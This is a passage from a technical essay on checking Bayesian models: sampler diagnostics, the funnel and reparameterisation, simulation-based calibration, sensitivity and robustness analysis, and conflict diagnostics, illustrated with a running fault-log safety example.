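The computer approximates the path with short straight steps of length ε, so the energy changes slightly. The algorithm accepts the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the increase in energy, and otherwise stays where it was. Stan tunes ε during a warm-up phase and ends each path roughly when it starts to turn back.

The steps must be short where the surface curves sharply. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) gives the condition for a stable path as ε√λ < 2, where ε is the step size and λ is the curvature. In the fault model, Stan works with the logarithm of the rate, and on that scale the curvature at the bottom of the valley is 731. The longest stable step is therefore 0.074, or two posterior standard deviations. The curvature changes little across this posterior, so one step size works everywhere.

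If a step is too long for the local curvature, the calculated energy rises sharply instead of staying nearly constant. Stan reports this as a divergence, which means the sampler may be missing the region where the path failed.

R-hat compares several chains started from different places. Its basic form is roughly the variance of all the draws together divided by the average variance within a chain, with the square root taken of the result. It is close to 1 if the chains have all settled in the same region. The usual limit is 1.01, which *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die* (2019) calls fairly arbitrary. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as well as the chains' draws do. It is usually lower than the actual number of draws because successive draws resemble each other.

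### The funnel

Hierarchical models, which estimate many related quantities together, often cause divergences. Radford Neal's standard example has one normal variable v, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and many normal variables xᵢ, with mean 0 and standard deviation e^(v/2). The standard deviation of the xᵢ is about 0.05 when v is −6 and about 20 when v is 6, so a plot of v against any xᵢ looks like a funnel with a narrow neck.

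The same shape appears if the analyst of the fault log gives each week its own rate. Let θⱼ be the logarithm of the daily rate in week j:

θⱼ ~ normal(μ, τ)

If the site really has a constant rate, 52 weeks of data cannot distinguish a τ of 0.05 from zero, so the posterior reaches down into the neck. An average week has 14 faults, which makes the curvature in the direction of θⱼ about 14 + 1/τ². This is the centred form of the model. In the non-centred form, the sampler works with standardised deviations zⱼ instead:

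zⱼ ~ normal(0, 1), θⱼ = μ + τzⱼ

The curvature in the direction of zⱼ is about 1 + 14τ².

| | Longest stable step at τ = 0.1 | Longest stable step at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred form | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Non-centred form | 1.87 | 2.00 |

In the centred form, a step of 0.1 works at τ = 0.1 but is five times too long at τ = 0.01. Rescaling the parameters doesn't solve this, because the neck and the mouth need different scales. In the non-centred form, nearly the same step suits both. The two forms are the same model, since they give the same probability to every set of weekly rates and every log and so make identical predictions, which means the divergences come from the choice of coordinates.

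A funnel slows the sampler down even when every path is stable. A path's momentum limits how far it can climb, and Betancourt and Girolami put that limit at about half the number of dimensions. In Neal's funnel with 100 xᵢ, the typical height changes by 600 between v = −6 and v = 6, so the sampler needs at least a dozen paths to get from one end to the other. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) shows that the non-centred form removes this steady slope.

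The non-centred form is not always better. At a site with 1,400 faults a week, the data would determine each θⱼ almost exactly. Any change in μ or τ would then require matching changes in all the zⱼ, and the funnel would reappear in the new coordinates. The best form depends on the data, which the analyst may not have when she writes the program.

Failing to sample the neck biases the results. *Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026) points out that a chain that never enters the neck can still look well mixed in ordinary plots. R-hat can also fail to detect the problem, because chains that all stay out of the neck will agree with one another. Betancourt and Girolami therefore recommend running at least one extra chain with a smaller step size to see whether the results change.

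### When the model does cause the trouble

A model can make sampling difficult by including parameters that the data cannot determine. Suppose the analyst writes the log rate as the sum of a site effect and a crew effect, but the site has only one crew. The data determine only the sum. With flat priors, the posterior is an endless ridge, and the chains drift along it. Gelman says this drift is easy to recognise because the draws reach absurd values, such as 8 kilograms for the weight of a person's liver.

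A conflict between the prior and the data can also give the posterior two peaks, but only for some distributions. A normal prior and normal noise always produce a single peak. If both have heavy tails, the posterior can have one peak near the prior and another near the data. For two t distributions with 4 degrees of freedom, centred 20 scale units apart, the posterior density midway between the peaks is less than a hundredth of the density at either peak, so chains will seldom move from one to the other.

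A missing component can have the same effect. Suppose the site averages 1 fault a day for four months, 4 a day for the next four, and 1 a day again for the last four. The analyst's model allows only one change of rate, at an unknown date. A change at the start of the bad period, with rates of about 1 and then 2.5, fits as well as one at the end, with rates of about 2.5 and then 1. The likelihood in between is lower by a factor of about 10²², so different chains will get stuck at different dates and R-hat will be high. Allowing a second change would fix both the model and the sampling.

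Gelman and colleagues traced a sampling failure to a flaw in their model of how often professional golfers sink putts from different distances. The model described errors in the angle and strength of the shot. Four chains of 2,000 iterations gave high R-hat values, so they plotted the rough fit against the data. The very large number of short putts had forced the curve to match those points almost exactly, which made it fit poorly at middle distances. No parameter values fitted all the data, and the chains had difficulty moving between values that suited different parts of it. Adding an error term for the model's own inaccuracy fixed both the fit and the sampling. The estimated error was only 0.3 percentage points, so a very small misfit had been enough to disrupt the sampler.

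A posterior with several peaks doesn't always mean the model is at fault. Gelman and colleagues mention gene regulation data that are consistent with two regimes in which the effect has opposite signs. If a sampler found only one of these regimes, its output would not show that the data are ambiguous.

### A correct model that would not converge

Margossian, Gelman and Vehtari (2020), in *Planetary motion*, simulated 40 noisy positions of a planet orbiting a star and tried to recover the physical quantities with the same model that had generated the data. The full model failed to converge, and it still failed when they simplified it to one unknown, the strength of gravity k. The fastest of eight chains finished in under a second and the slowest took 75 minutes. R-hat for k was 3.15, and 4,000 draws had an effective sample size of about 9. The draws averaged 4.02, while the true value of k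 was 1.

Plotting each chain's predictions separately revealed the cause. Only the chains near k = 1 matched the observed orbit, so the data were not ambiguous about k. The others were stuck in small local peaks. A higher k means a stronger pull and a shorter orbit, and at certain values of k some simulated positions happen to line up with the observed ones. These values fit very badly, but slightly better than their neighbours. Stan's default starting points for k ranged from 0.13 to 7.4, and chains that started too high could not reach the region near k = 1.

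Neither the model nor the code was wrong. A stronger prior would have left the local peaks in place, and more data would have made them steeper. Margossian and colleagues instead used Pathfinder, a fast approximate algorithm, to choose better starting points. All eight chains then finished within 1.4 seconds, with an R-hat of 1.00 and an estimate of 1.000.

Computation can also fail when the model is correct but the data are weak. Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations from a sum of two declining exponential curves. Stan easily recovered decay rates of 0.1 and 2.0, but it converged very poorly when the rates were 0.1 and 0.2, because a single exponential curve could match the sum almost perfectly. Modest priors stabilised the computation by supplying information that the data lacked.

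### A wrong program that ran perfectly

During the 2014 football World Cup, Gelman estimated the teams' abilities from the goal differences in their matches. He expected extra goals in one-sided games to carry less information, so he modelled the square root of each difference, with a minus sign for defeats. In *Stan analyzes World Cup data* (Gelman, 2014), R-hat was 1 for every parameter and the estimates looked sensible, but far more than 5 per cent of the games fell outside the model's 95 per cent predictive intervals.

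Gelman first suspected the statistical assumptions. He tried heavier-tailed noise, included the uncertainty in the abilities, and rounded the predictions to whole goals. None of this helped. Two days later, in *Stan World Cup update* (Gelman, 2014), he refitted the model to the plain goal differences, and the intervals looked fine. He found it hard to believe that the square root could matter so much, so he reread the code. One line gave the sign as +0.5 or −0.5 instead of +1 or −1. This halved every square root, so a four-goal win counted as a one-goal win after squaring.

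In *Debugging a model*, Gelman and Vehtari (2021) reran both versions. Correcting the line raised the estimated noise from 0.42 to 0.84, but R-hat was about 1.0 in both. The sampler had accurately computed the posterior for the wrong numbers. A posterior predictive check was needed to show that something was wrong, and a second model to show where to look.

The Poisson model of the fault log is an even clearer case, because its code is correct. Its posterior depends only on the total number of faults. If a Poisson site and a negative binomial site each logged 730 faults, Stan would return the same draws for both, apart from rounding, given the same random seed. R-hat, the effective sample size and the number of divergences would also match, so the analyst could not use any sampler diagnostic to tell which site she has.

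### Testing the inference with simulated data

Simulation-based calibration tests directly whether a program and its algorithm recover the posterior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the current version. For the fault model, it works like this:

1. Draw a rate θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a 365-day log at that rate.
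3. Fit the model to the simulated log and keep, say, 99 draws, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent.
4. Count how many of the draws are below θ̃. This number is the rank, which lies between 0 and 99.
5. Repeat the process many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If everything works, each rank is equally likely. The reason is that

p(θ̃) p(y | θ̃) = p(y) p(θ̃ | y)

The left side describes how the analyst made the pair, by drawing a rate and then a log. The right side shows that, given the log, θ̃ is itself a draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to take any rank among 99 other posterior draws.

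The shape of the histogram helps identify the error. If the computed posteriors are too narrow, θ̃ falls above or below most of the draws too often, and the histogram is high at both ends. If they are too wide, it is high in the middle. If the draws are too low, the ranks cluster at the high end. For example, if the programmer confused `poisson_log` with `poisson`, nearly every rank would be 99, because the logarithm of a rate is always lower than the rate. The method would also have caught the football bug, provided the simulated goal differences went through the faulty line, because the true noise would nearly always exceed the halved estimate.

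A uniform rank histogram for the parameters can hide a serious failure. If a program ignored the data and returned draws from the prior, θ̃ would be one more draw from the same prior, so its rank would be uniform. To catch this, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, recommend also ranking quantities that depend on the data, particularly the log-likelihood. A simulated log is usually far more likely under the true rate than under random draws from the prior, so a program that ignored the data would give extreme ranks. Modrák, Moon and colleagues also note that a failed check does not show whether the simulator, the program or the algorithm is at fault.

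### Calibration near the real data

Averaging over the prior can also hide errors, because the algorithm may fail only for a small range of parameter values or err in opposite directions in different regions. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) therefore draw parameters from the posterior for the real data, simulate a new dataset from them, fit the model to the real and simulated data together, and rank the original parameters among the draws from that fit.

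They tested this on a hierarchical model with 50 groups of five observations. With 500 simulations from the prior, neither the centred nor the non-centred form showed a calibration problem. They then used two specific datasets. In the first, the groups differed greatly and the measurements were precise, and the non-centred form gave too little probability to high values of the overall mean and of τ. In the second, the groups were similar and the measurements noisy, and the centred form often overestimated τ. Stan's warnings also flagged the unsuitable form in each case, but did not show the direction of the bias. The direction matters for a safety claim because a model that understates how much fault rates vary will usually understate the chance of a day with very many faults.

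A calibration check can also show that an algorithm fails only on implausible data. For a model of hare and lynx populations, simulations from the prior suggested a problem with the inference. Simulations near the historical data showed no problem, and each ran more than five times faster. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) goes beyond checking and uses the simulations to correct the posterior intervals.

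None of these methods compares the model with the world. The prior version does not use the real log, and the posterior version uses it only through the posterior, which for the fault model depends only on the total. All the additional data come from the Poisson model. If the computation is exact, the ranks are uniform however badly the model describes the site. Talts and colleagues state this limit, and Modrák and colleagues say that the method has to be combined with others, such as posterior predictive checks.

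This limit also makes the method useful for diagnosis, because misspecification cannot cause the inference to fail the check. If the inference passes for data close to the real data and the fitted model still cannot reproduce the real data, the analyst has good reason to blame the model.

### What warnings and clean runs are worth

A warning is a strong reason not to use the draws. The planetary chains gave an estimate of 4.02 for k, and a safety calculation based on that number would be worthless even though the model was exactly right. The same warning is weak evidence of misspecification until the analyst finds its cause. It counts against the model if she traces it to data that no parameter values fit, as in the golf example, but it is little evidence against the model if it disappears when she changes the coordinates or the starting points.

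We can judge a model by its posterior only after a clean run. For the Poisson model, a clean run is equally likely at either site, so it gives no evidence about whether the site is Poisson. In models where misfit would distort the posterior's shape, a clean run gives some evidence against misfit, but only misfit of that kind.

Treating a clean run as the goal is therefore risky. Gelman and colleagues warn that haphazardly changing a model until the computational problems disappear can invalidate its conclusions. Suppose the analyst gives each day its own fault rate, gets divergences, and then returns to a single constant rate. The warnings will stop, but the model will again badly understate the chance of a day with 10 or more faults. AI agents that revise models using sampler warnings as feedback face the same risk.

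## How much do the conclusions depend on the prior and the likelihood?

Two models can pass the same checks and still give different answers for the quantity that matters. The negative binomial model of the fault log assumes that the daily rate follows a gamma distribution. An analyst could just as well use a lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance. The two models then give the same mean and variance for the daily counts, and their predicted shares of fault-free days differ by only 2 percentage points. After a year, the expected difference in elpd is about 1 nat, which is too little to choose between them. Suppose the site adds a second limit, requiring the probability of 20 or more faults in a day to be below 0.0001. The gamma version gives 0.00001 and meets the limit, while the lognormal version gives 0.00013 and breaks it.

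Sensitivity analysis looks for disagreements of this kind. The analyst changes an assumption, recomputes the conclusion and sees how far it moves.

### Power-scaling

Refitting a model for every change takes time, and many analysts never do it. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose a cheap check that needs only the existing draws. It raises either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1. For the prior, this gives:

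p_α(θ | y) ∝ p(θ)^α p(y | θ)

Raising the likelihood to a power gives a tempered posterior, which the analyst uses here only to see how much the conclusions change. A power above 1 strengthens the prior or likelihood, whichever is scaled, and a power below 1 weakens it. Squaring the likelihood has the same effect as observing every data point twice.

Suppose the prior for some quantity is normal(0, 1) and the data have a mean of 3 with a standard error of 1. The prior and the data are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between them, at 1.5. Squaring the prior doubles its precision and moves the posterior mean to (2 × 0 + 1 × 3)/3 = 1. Squaring the likelihood instead moves it to (1 × 0 + 2 × 3)/3 = 2. The posterior mean is sensitive to both changes and moves in opposite directions, which indicates a prior-data conflict. With a normal(0, 10) prior, the posterior mean would be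 2.97, and squaring either part would move it by no more than 0.03.

The method avoids refitting by weighting each draw θˢ by p(θˢ)^(α−1) when it scales the prior, or by p(y | θˢ)^(α−1) when it scales the likelihood. It stabilises the weights with the same Pareto smoothing as PSIS-LOO, so a high Pareto k is again a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

The method then measures how far each parameter's posterior has moved. If P is the original cumulative distribution and Q the scaled one, the cumulative Jensen-Shannon divergence is

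CJS(P‖Q) = ∫ P log₂[2P / (P + Q)] dθ + (1 / (2 ln 2)) ∫ (Q − P) dθ

and the distance is

√{ [CJS(P‖Q) + CJS(Q‖P)] / ∫ (P + Q) dθ }

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. The R package priorsense computes it at α = 1.01 and α = 1/1.01 and reports how fast it grows per doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues treat 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, a value of 0.05 corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. In the example with the conflict, the mean initially moves at a rate of 0.74 posterior standard deviations per doubling, whether the analyst scales the prior or the likelihood.

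| Sensitivity to the prior | Sensitivity to the likelihood | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The data dominate the prior |
| High | High | The prior and the data conflict |
| High | Low | The data are weak compared with the prior |

Claims about rare events often fall in the last row. Kallioinen and colleagues describe a researcher who expects an event in about 1 case in 1,000 and sees none in 100 cases. Her posterior then depends mostly on what she believed beforehand.

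Their main example predicts body fat from thirteen simple measurements. Every coefficient had a normal(0, 1) prior, which had looked reasonable in prior predictive checks, and the posterior looked fine. But the coefficient for wrist size had a prior sensitivity of 0.12 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.09. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so a plausible wrist coefficient is larger, and the prior had been pulling the estimate towards zero. After the researchers scaled each prior to its measurement, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the prior sensitivity disappeared.

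They had chosen that prior by default, so it made sense to change it. When a prior expresses real knowledge, its influence on the result may be justified, and Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop.

Applying the check to the quantity of interest is also important. At the site with three days of logs, the manager's confident gamma(50, 25) prior brought the probability of 10 or more faults down to 0.000075, within the limit. Taking the square root of that prior (α = ½) barely changes the estimated rate, from 2.00 to 2.03, but it raises that probability to 0.00012, so the site now fails. The safety claim therefore depends on how sure the manager is, even though her best guess agrees with the data.

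Power-scaling tests only one kind of change, so it cannot shift a prior sideways without also altering its width or shape. Using data from 50 children with ear infections, Kallioinen and colleagues deliberately chose an unreasonable prior for how much the children differed. The check flagged that parameter but not the treatment effects, even though the estimates of those effects changed under a more reasonable prior.

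### Sets of priors and worst cases

A more demanding approach is to consider a whole set of priors and report the range of conclusions. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review this work, which flourished in the 1980s and early 1990s. One well-known set, from James Berger and Mark Berliner, mixes the chosen prior π₀ with a contaminating prior q:

π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q

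Here ε is the share of the prior that the analyst is unsure of. Berger advised limiting q, for example to distributions with a single peak, because otherwise the set of priors may be too large to be useful.

For the manager's prior and three days of logs, the worst case over every possible q with ε = 0.1 puts the whole contaminating share on a rate of about 4.15 faults a day. This raises the probability of 10 or more faults from 0.000075 to 0.00022, so the safety claim fails if we allow even a 10 per cent chance that her belief is badly wrong. With the full year's log and the original gamma(1, 1) prior, the worst case is only 0.000063, because the data restrict the rate too tightly for contamination of this size to push the probability past the limit. But every prior in the set still leads to a Poisson distribution, so the worst case doesn't cover the true probability at the negative binomial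 site, which is over 90 times higher.

Watson and Holmes drop the requirement that the alternatives come from the same likelihood. They start with the distribution π that the model gives to whatever determines the loss, such as a future observation. They then look for the distribution with the highest expected loss among all those whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from π is at most C. The solution has a simple form:

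π_worst(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp[λ L(θ)]

where L is the loss and λ increases with C. The analyst can approximate it by giving each draw the weight exp[λ L(θˢ)], as long as C is small.

For the fault log, let the loss be 1 on a day with 10 or more faults and 0 otherwise. The Poisson forecast stops meeting the specification when the divergence radius C reaches 0.00002. The site with a variance of 2.2, which often looks like a Poisson site in a year-long log, has a divergence of 0.0023. At that radius, the worst-case expected loss is 0.0011, which is 11 times the limit.

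| Change to the Poisson analysis of the full log | Probability of 10 or more faults | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000048 | Yes |
| Square the prior | 0.000047 | Yes |
| Square the likelihood | 0.000047 | Yes |
| Worst prior with 10 per cent contamination | 0.000063 | Yes |
| Worst forecast within a divergence of 0.0023 | 0.0011 | No |
| Negative binomial with variance 4 | 0.0059 | No |

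The conclusion is stable only against changes that keep the Poisson distribution. An analyst who stopped after the contaminated priors would miss this limit, because stability under the changes tried does not guarantee stability under others.

Worst-case analysis has the opposite weakness, because it can include far too much. A radius of 0.135 is just large enough to include the negative binomial site, but the worst case at that radius is 0.026, more than four times the true probability. Watson and Holmes regard the choice of radius as an open problem. They discuss a suggestion from the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent to include the models that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the original. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) objects that these neighbourhoods are abstract and questions whether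 each distribution in them corresponds to a prior and a likelihood. It suggests keeping only alternatives that can predict the actual data.

A small change to a model can change which decision is best while barely changing the expected loss. Watson and Holmes compared schedules for breast cancer screening, and the best one started at age 59 with a screen every 15 months. Very small changes to the model made a different schedule best, but the leading schedules had almost the same expected loss, so choosing the wrong one would have added little loss.

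### Dropping a little of the data

A conclusion may also depend on a few observations. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask how much a result could change if someone removed a small share of the data, such as the most influential 1 per cent. Rerunning the analysis without each possible subset is impractical. With 400 observations and an analysis that takes one second, doing this for every set of four would take over 33 years.

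They instead give each observation a weight of 1 and calculate how quickly the result changes as each weight falls. They sort the observations by this influence, remove those that push the result furthest in the chosen direction, and rerun the analysis once. The rerun gives a definite lower bound on the worst case, since removing those observations actually produces that change.

They applied this to a study in Oregon, where a lottery gave some low-income adults access to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Among people who enrolled because they won, Medicaid raised the share whose health was not poor by an estimated 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. Removing 155 people, or 0.66 per cent of the sample, made the estimate slightly negative. Removing 219 people, or 0.94 per cent, made it negative and statistically significant.

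This does not show that the Oregon model was wrong. Broderick and colleagues prove that a correct model with no outliers can be just as sensitive, and that collecting more data need not help. Suppose a conclusion would change if the estimate moved by Δ. Sampling error alone could plausibly account for a move of that size if

Δ < 1.96 σ / √N

where N is the number of observations and σ measures the noise in the problem. Dropping a share a of the data can produce the move if, approximately,

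Δ < σ J(a)

where J(a) depends on the share and on the shape of the influences. The first limit shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. Broderick and colleagues advise treating a sensitive result as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, rather than throwing it away.

The evidence against the Poisson model in the fault log remains strong without the three worst days. If those days had 12, 10 and 9 faults, removing them would lower the ratio of the variance to the mean from 2.0 to about 1.8, which is still more than ten standard deviations above 1. But a direct estimate of how often the site has 10 or more faults depends on about two days a year, and would be zero without them.

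### Brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) proves that, under weak conditions, a change to the model too small to notice can reverse any Bayesian conclusion. So two analysts with arbitrarily close models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much there is.

The result depends on what "close" means. Their theorem uses either the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, or the Prokhorov metric, which also tolerates small shifts in the outcomes. It assumes that the probability of any particular measurement goes to zero as the precision increases. For any distance above zero, if the measurements are precise enough, the possible posterior estimates of a quantity cover at least the whole range that the original prior allowed.

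In their example, an analyst wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from one observation, at ½. In her model, a parameter θ moves the distribution from one end of the interval to the other, and she considers all values of θ equally likely. Her posterior estimate is ½. A second model is identical except that, for every θ below 0.999, it multiplies the density in a very narrow gap around ½ by a billionth. Because the gap is narrow, the two models give nearly the same probability to every event. But the observation fell in the gap, so under the second model it almost rules out every θ below 0.999, and the estimate is close to 1. A mirror-image model gives an estimate close to 0.

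Owhadi and colleagues answer the objection that nobody would choose the second model without having seen the data. They argue that worst-case priors always depend on the data, so the objection would rule out all robust Bayesian analysis. They accept that one could instead ask how often two priors would disagree over repeated datasets. Measuring closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives robustness in that sense. Conditional on the observed dataset, however, sensitivity to small changes can still grow without limit as the dataset gets larger.

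A critic can also complain that the second model makes the observed data absurdly improbable. Owhadi and colleagues therefore tried requiring every distribution in the model to give the data a probability within a factor c of a reference value. In one example, the highest possible prior estimate was 0.5, and the highest possible posterior estimate was

1 / (1 + 1/c²)

The bound is 0.8 for c = 2 and 0.99 for c = 10. With c = 1 the estimate cannot change, but then the analyst cannot learn anything from the data, because every distribution predicts them equally well. If the tolerance applies to each of n observations separately, c² becomes c^(2n). With 365 observations and a tolerance of 1 per cent each, the bound is above 0.999.

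Owhadi and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover cases with finitely many possible outcomes, where inference is robust. It also does not cover the fault log, because a count of exactly 2 keeps its probability however precise the measurement is. A companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), says that the problem does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods. Owhadi and colleagues suggest using coarser models and checking them from outside, for instance with posterior predictive checks. Such a check would catch the second model in their example, because after fitting, its simulated values are typically near 1 and only about 1 in 1,000 is at or below ½, where the real observation was.

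The theorem is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary, well-checked analysis is wrong, but it gives analysts a strong reason not to claim that a conclusion must be right because the model is close to the truth, unless they specify which distance they mean and explain why a small distance of that kind makes the conclusion reliable.

### Assumptions that data cannot test

Some assumptions concern things nobody recorded, so more data of the same kind cannot test them. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (Oganisian, 2026) shows how to examine such assumptions in Stan. The analyst adds parameters that describe how an assumption might fail, fixes them at a range of values, and refits the model at each one. The data cannot identify these parameters, so any information about them has to come from outside the data.

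One example uses simulated records of 300 patients. Treated patients were 31 percentage points less likely to go into remission than untreated ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 23 to 39 points. This is the effect of the treatment only if the model includes everything that influenced both who received it and who recovered. Suppose it leaves out the patients' level of toxicity at the start, U, which has a standard normal distribution. Oganisian adds it to both parts of the model:

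logit P(remission) = η₀ + η₁ (treatment) + η₂ (recorded factor) + ξ₁ U

logit P(treatment) = γ₀ + γ₁ (recorded factor) + ξ₂ U

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. With ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0 there is no hidden confounding. If toxicity makes treatment more likely and remission less likely, the interval reaches zero once both coefficients are about 1 in absolute value. A one-standard-deviation change in toxicity then changes the odds of treatment and the odds of remission by a factor of about 2.7 each. Oganisian considers effects of this size fairly typical and concludes that the result is sensitive to hidden confounding.

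Missing records raise the same problem. In another of Oganisian's examples, only 74 of 1,000 simulated patients have a known outcome. If the outcomes are missing at random, given the treatment and the recorded factor, the estimated benefit is 17 percentage points, with an interval from −9 to 41. If remission instead roughly doubles the odds that a treated patient's outcome is missing, the interval no longer includes zero. At the fault site, a single unlogged day could matter as much. If it had 10 or more faults, it alone would put that year's share of such days at 1 in 365, 27 times the limit.

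Confounding is especially dangerous in a world model that must predict the effects of actions. Suppose the site's operators slow the machines down in hot weather, when faults are more common, and nobody logs the temperature. The model could then learn that slowing down causes faults, and a controller that relied on it would speed the machines up on the hottest days. The model could still make accurate predictions for new days as long as the operators kept to their habit.

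Oganisian calls it lazy to object only that an unmeasured confounder may exist, since that is always true. A useful critic names one, such as temperature, and says in which direction and how strongly it might act. The analyst can then calculate how strong its effect would have to be to reverse the conclusion, and engineers who know the machines can judge whether that is plausible.

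## How is a large model checked part by part?

The British research agency ARIA hopes to assemble world models from separately built parts. A model of a whole factory, for example, might combine a model of how faults arise with models of the sensors and the operators. The analyst usually observes only the final output, so checks on the whole model can miss errors in two hidden parts that cancel each other out.

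Suppose the machines at the fault site produce a Poisson-distributed number of faults with a mean of 4 a day, and the sensors record each fault with probability one half. The logged counts then follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. An analyst who assumes perfect sensors will fit a rate of 2 and predict the distribution of logged counts correctly, so she cannot detect the mistake by collecting a longer log. Her model gives a probability of 0.000046 for 10 or more faults in a day, but the true probability is 0.0081, or 81 times the limit. She needs separate evidence about one of the parts, such as an engineer's hand count of the actual faults. In a week, he would count about 28, while the log would show about 14.

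### The same hospitals or new ones

Hierarchical models always have a hidden layer. Dey, Gelfand and colleagues point out in *Simulation Based Model Checking for Hierarchical Models* that such a model can fail at any level. It may have outliers or the wrong averages or spread, or it may treat groups as interchangeable when they are not.

Suppose an analyst compares infection rates in 20 hospitals, using this model:

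yᵢ ~ normal(θᵢ, 0.5), θᵢ ~ normal(μ, τ)

Here yᵢ is the measured number of infections per 1,000 patients at hospital i, relative to the national average, and θᵢ is the true figure. The first 19 measurements average 0 with a variance of 2, and the twentieth is 10. The lower level, which describes measurement error, is correct, but the upper level is wrong because θ₂₀ does not come from the same normal distribution as the other θᵢ.

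An ordinary posterior predictive check simulates new measurements at the same hospitals. It draws each θᵢ from its posterior, which gives 96 per cent of the weight to that hospital's own measurement. For the twentieth hospital the posterior centres on about 9.7, so simulated measurements of 10 or more are common. With the highest measurement as the test statistic, the p-value is about 0.31. The upper level hardly affects this result, and would matter much more only if the hospitals had so little data that their estimates depended heavily on μ and τ.

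To test the upper level, the analyst can keep μ and τ but draw 20 new hospitals from normal(μ, τ) before simulating their measurements. The p-value then falls to about 0.02. *Comment* (2007), a response to Bayarri and Castellanos, recommends this kind of replication for checking the upper level.

This second check is still too lenient because the twentieth hospital raised the estimate of τ from 1.3 to 2.6, which makes extreme hospitals look more normal. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) addresses this problem by extending Bayarri and Berger's partial posterior to hierarchical models. Here that amounts to estimating μ and τ from the other 19 hospitals.

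| How the analyst simulates the highest measurement | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|
| Same 20 hospitals | 0.31 |
| 20 new hospitals, with μ and τ fitted to all the data | 0.02 |
| 20 new hospitals, with the highest measurement removed from the fit | 0.00002 |

In their *Rejoinder* (2007), Bayarri and Castellanos describe their goal as modest but crucial. They wanted to find the right distribution to compare the data with when the prior on quantities like μ and τ is too vague to integrate to 1. They agree with their critics that analysts should also look at graphs.

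*Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 2007) compares two estimates of each hospital's θᵢ, one from the hospital's own data and one predicted from all the other hospitals. For the twentieth hospital, the estimates differ by 10 with a standard deviation of 1.45, or nearly seven standard deviations. Predicting the hospital's measurement from the other 19 gives the same answer. The paper shows that the p-value from its method matches the one from this kind of cross-validated prediction exactly or closely, and that the method applies more widely.

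This approach normally requires a new fit for every group, which is slow with Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) speeds it up by approximating the posterior without sampling.

Holdout checks face the same choice between old and new groups. Li and Huggins advise holding out some observations within each group to test the lower level, and holding out whole groups to test the upper level. (Their advice on the divided version of the check reverses the two, which looks like a slip.)

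### Splitting a node

Larger models often form a graph instead of a simple hierarchy. Each node is a quantity, and arrows show which quantities directly determine the distribution of others. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, extended Marshall and Spiegelhalter's comparison to any node in such a graph. They note that Bayarri and Castellanos had compared several methods and found that only their own and this one consistently detected conflict. Node-splitting works as follows:

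1. Choose a quantity θ that more than one part of the model informs.
2. Divide the evidence about θ into two independent groups, and replace θ with two copies, θₐ and θ_b, one for each group.
3. Give a copy that has lost its prior a new one that has little influence on the result.
4. Fit both halves and compute the difference δ = θₐ − θ_b for each pair of draws, after transforming θ if necessary to a scale on which a flat prior is reasonable.
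5. Compute the conflict p-value, c = 2 min{Pr(δ > 0), Pr(δ ≤ 0)}. A value near 0 means that the two groups of evidence disagree.

The formula in the last step suits a difference δ whose distribution has a single peak and is roughly symmetric. For other distributions, Presanis and colleagues suggest a one-sided version or one based on the density of δ.

One model checked with this method combined twelve data sources to study HIV among women attending prenatal clinics. Some sources measured a quantity directly. For example, one found that 12 of 882 women had recently injected drugs, and another that 10 of 473 women who injected drugs had HIV. Other sources provided only indirect evidence, through formulas linking the quantities. The two studies of drug use conflicted with the rest of the model.

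In a rough calculation, multiplying the results of the two studies gives about 29 infected women who inject drugs per 100,000 women at the clinics, but five of the other sources, which cover infections and diagnoses, together imply about 7. This conflict does not show which side is wrong. The two studies may have recruited unusual groups of women, or one of the linking formulas may be false.

Sources of evidence can conflict even when a model fits all its data. Presanis and colleagues also examined a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England, splitting it in two at the number of people with symptoms. One side used blood tests for past infection and earlier estimates of how many infections cause symptoms. The other used official estimates based on visits to doctors, and data on hospital admissions and deaths. The full model fitted both sides by putting the share of infections with symptoms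 in an implausibly low range, so the conflict did not appear as poor fit. The split revealed the conflict in children, with p-values below 0.1. It found no conflict in adults, because there were too few blood tests to give a precise estimate.

A passed split is therefore weak evidence when either side is very uncertain, or when both sides share the same error and so agree on a wrong answer.

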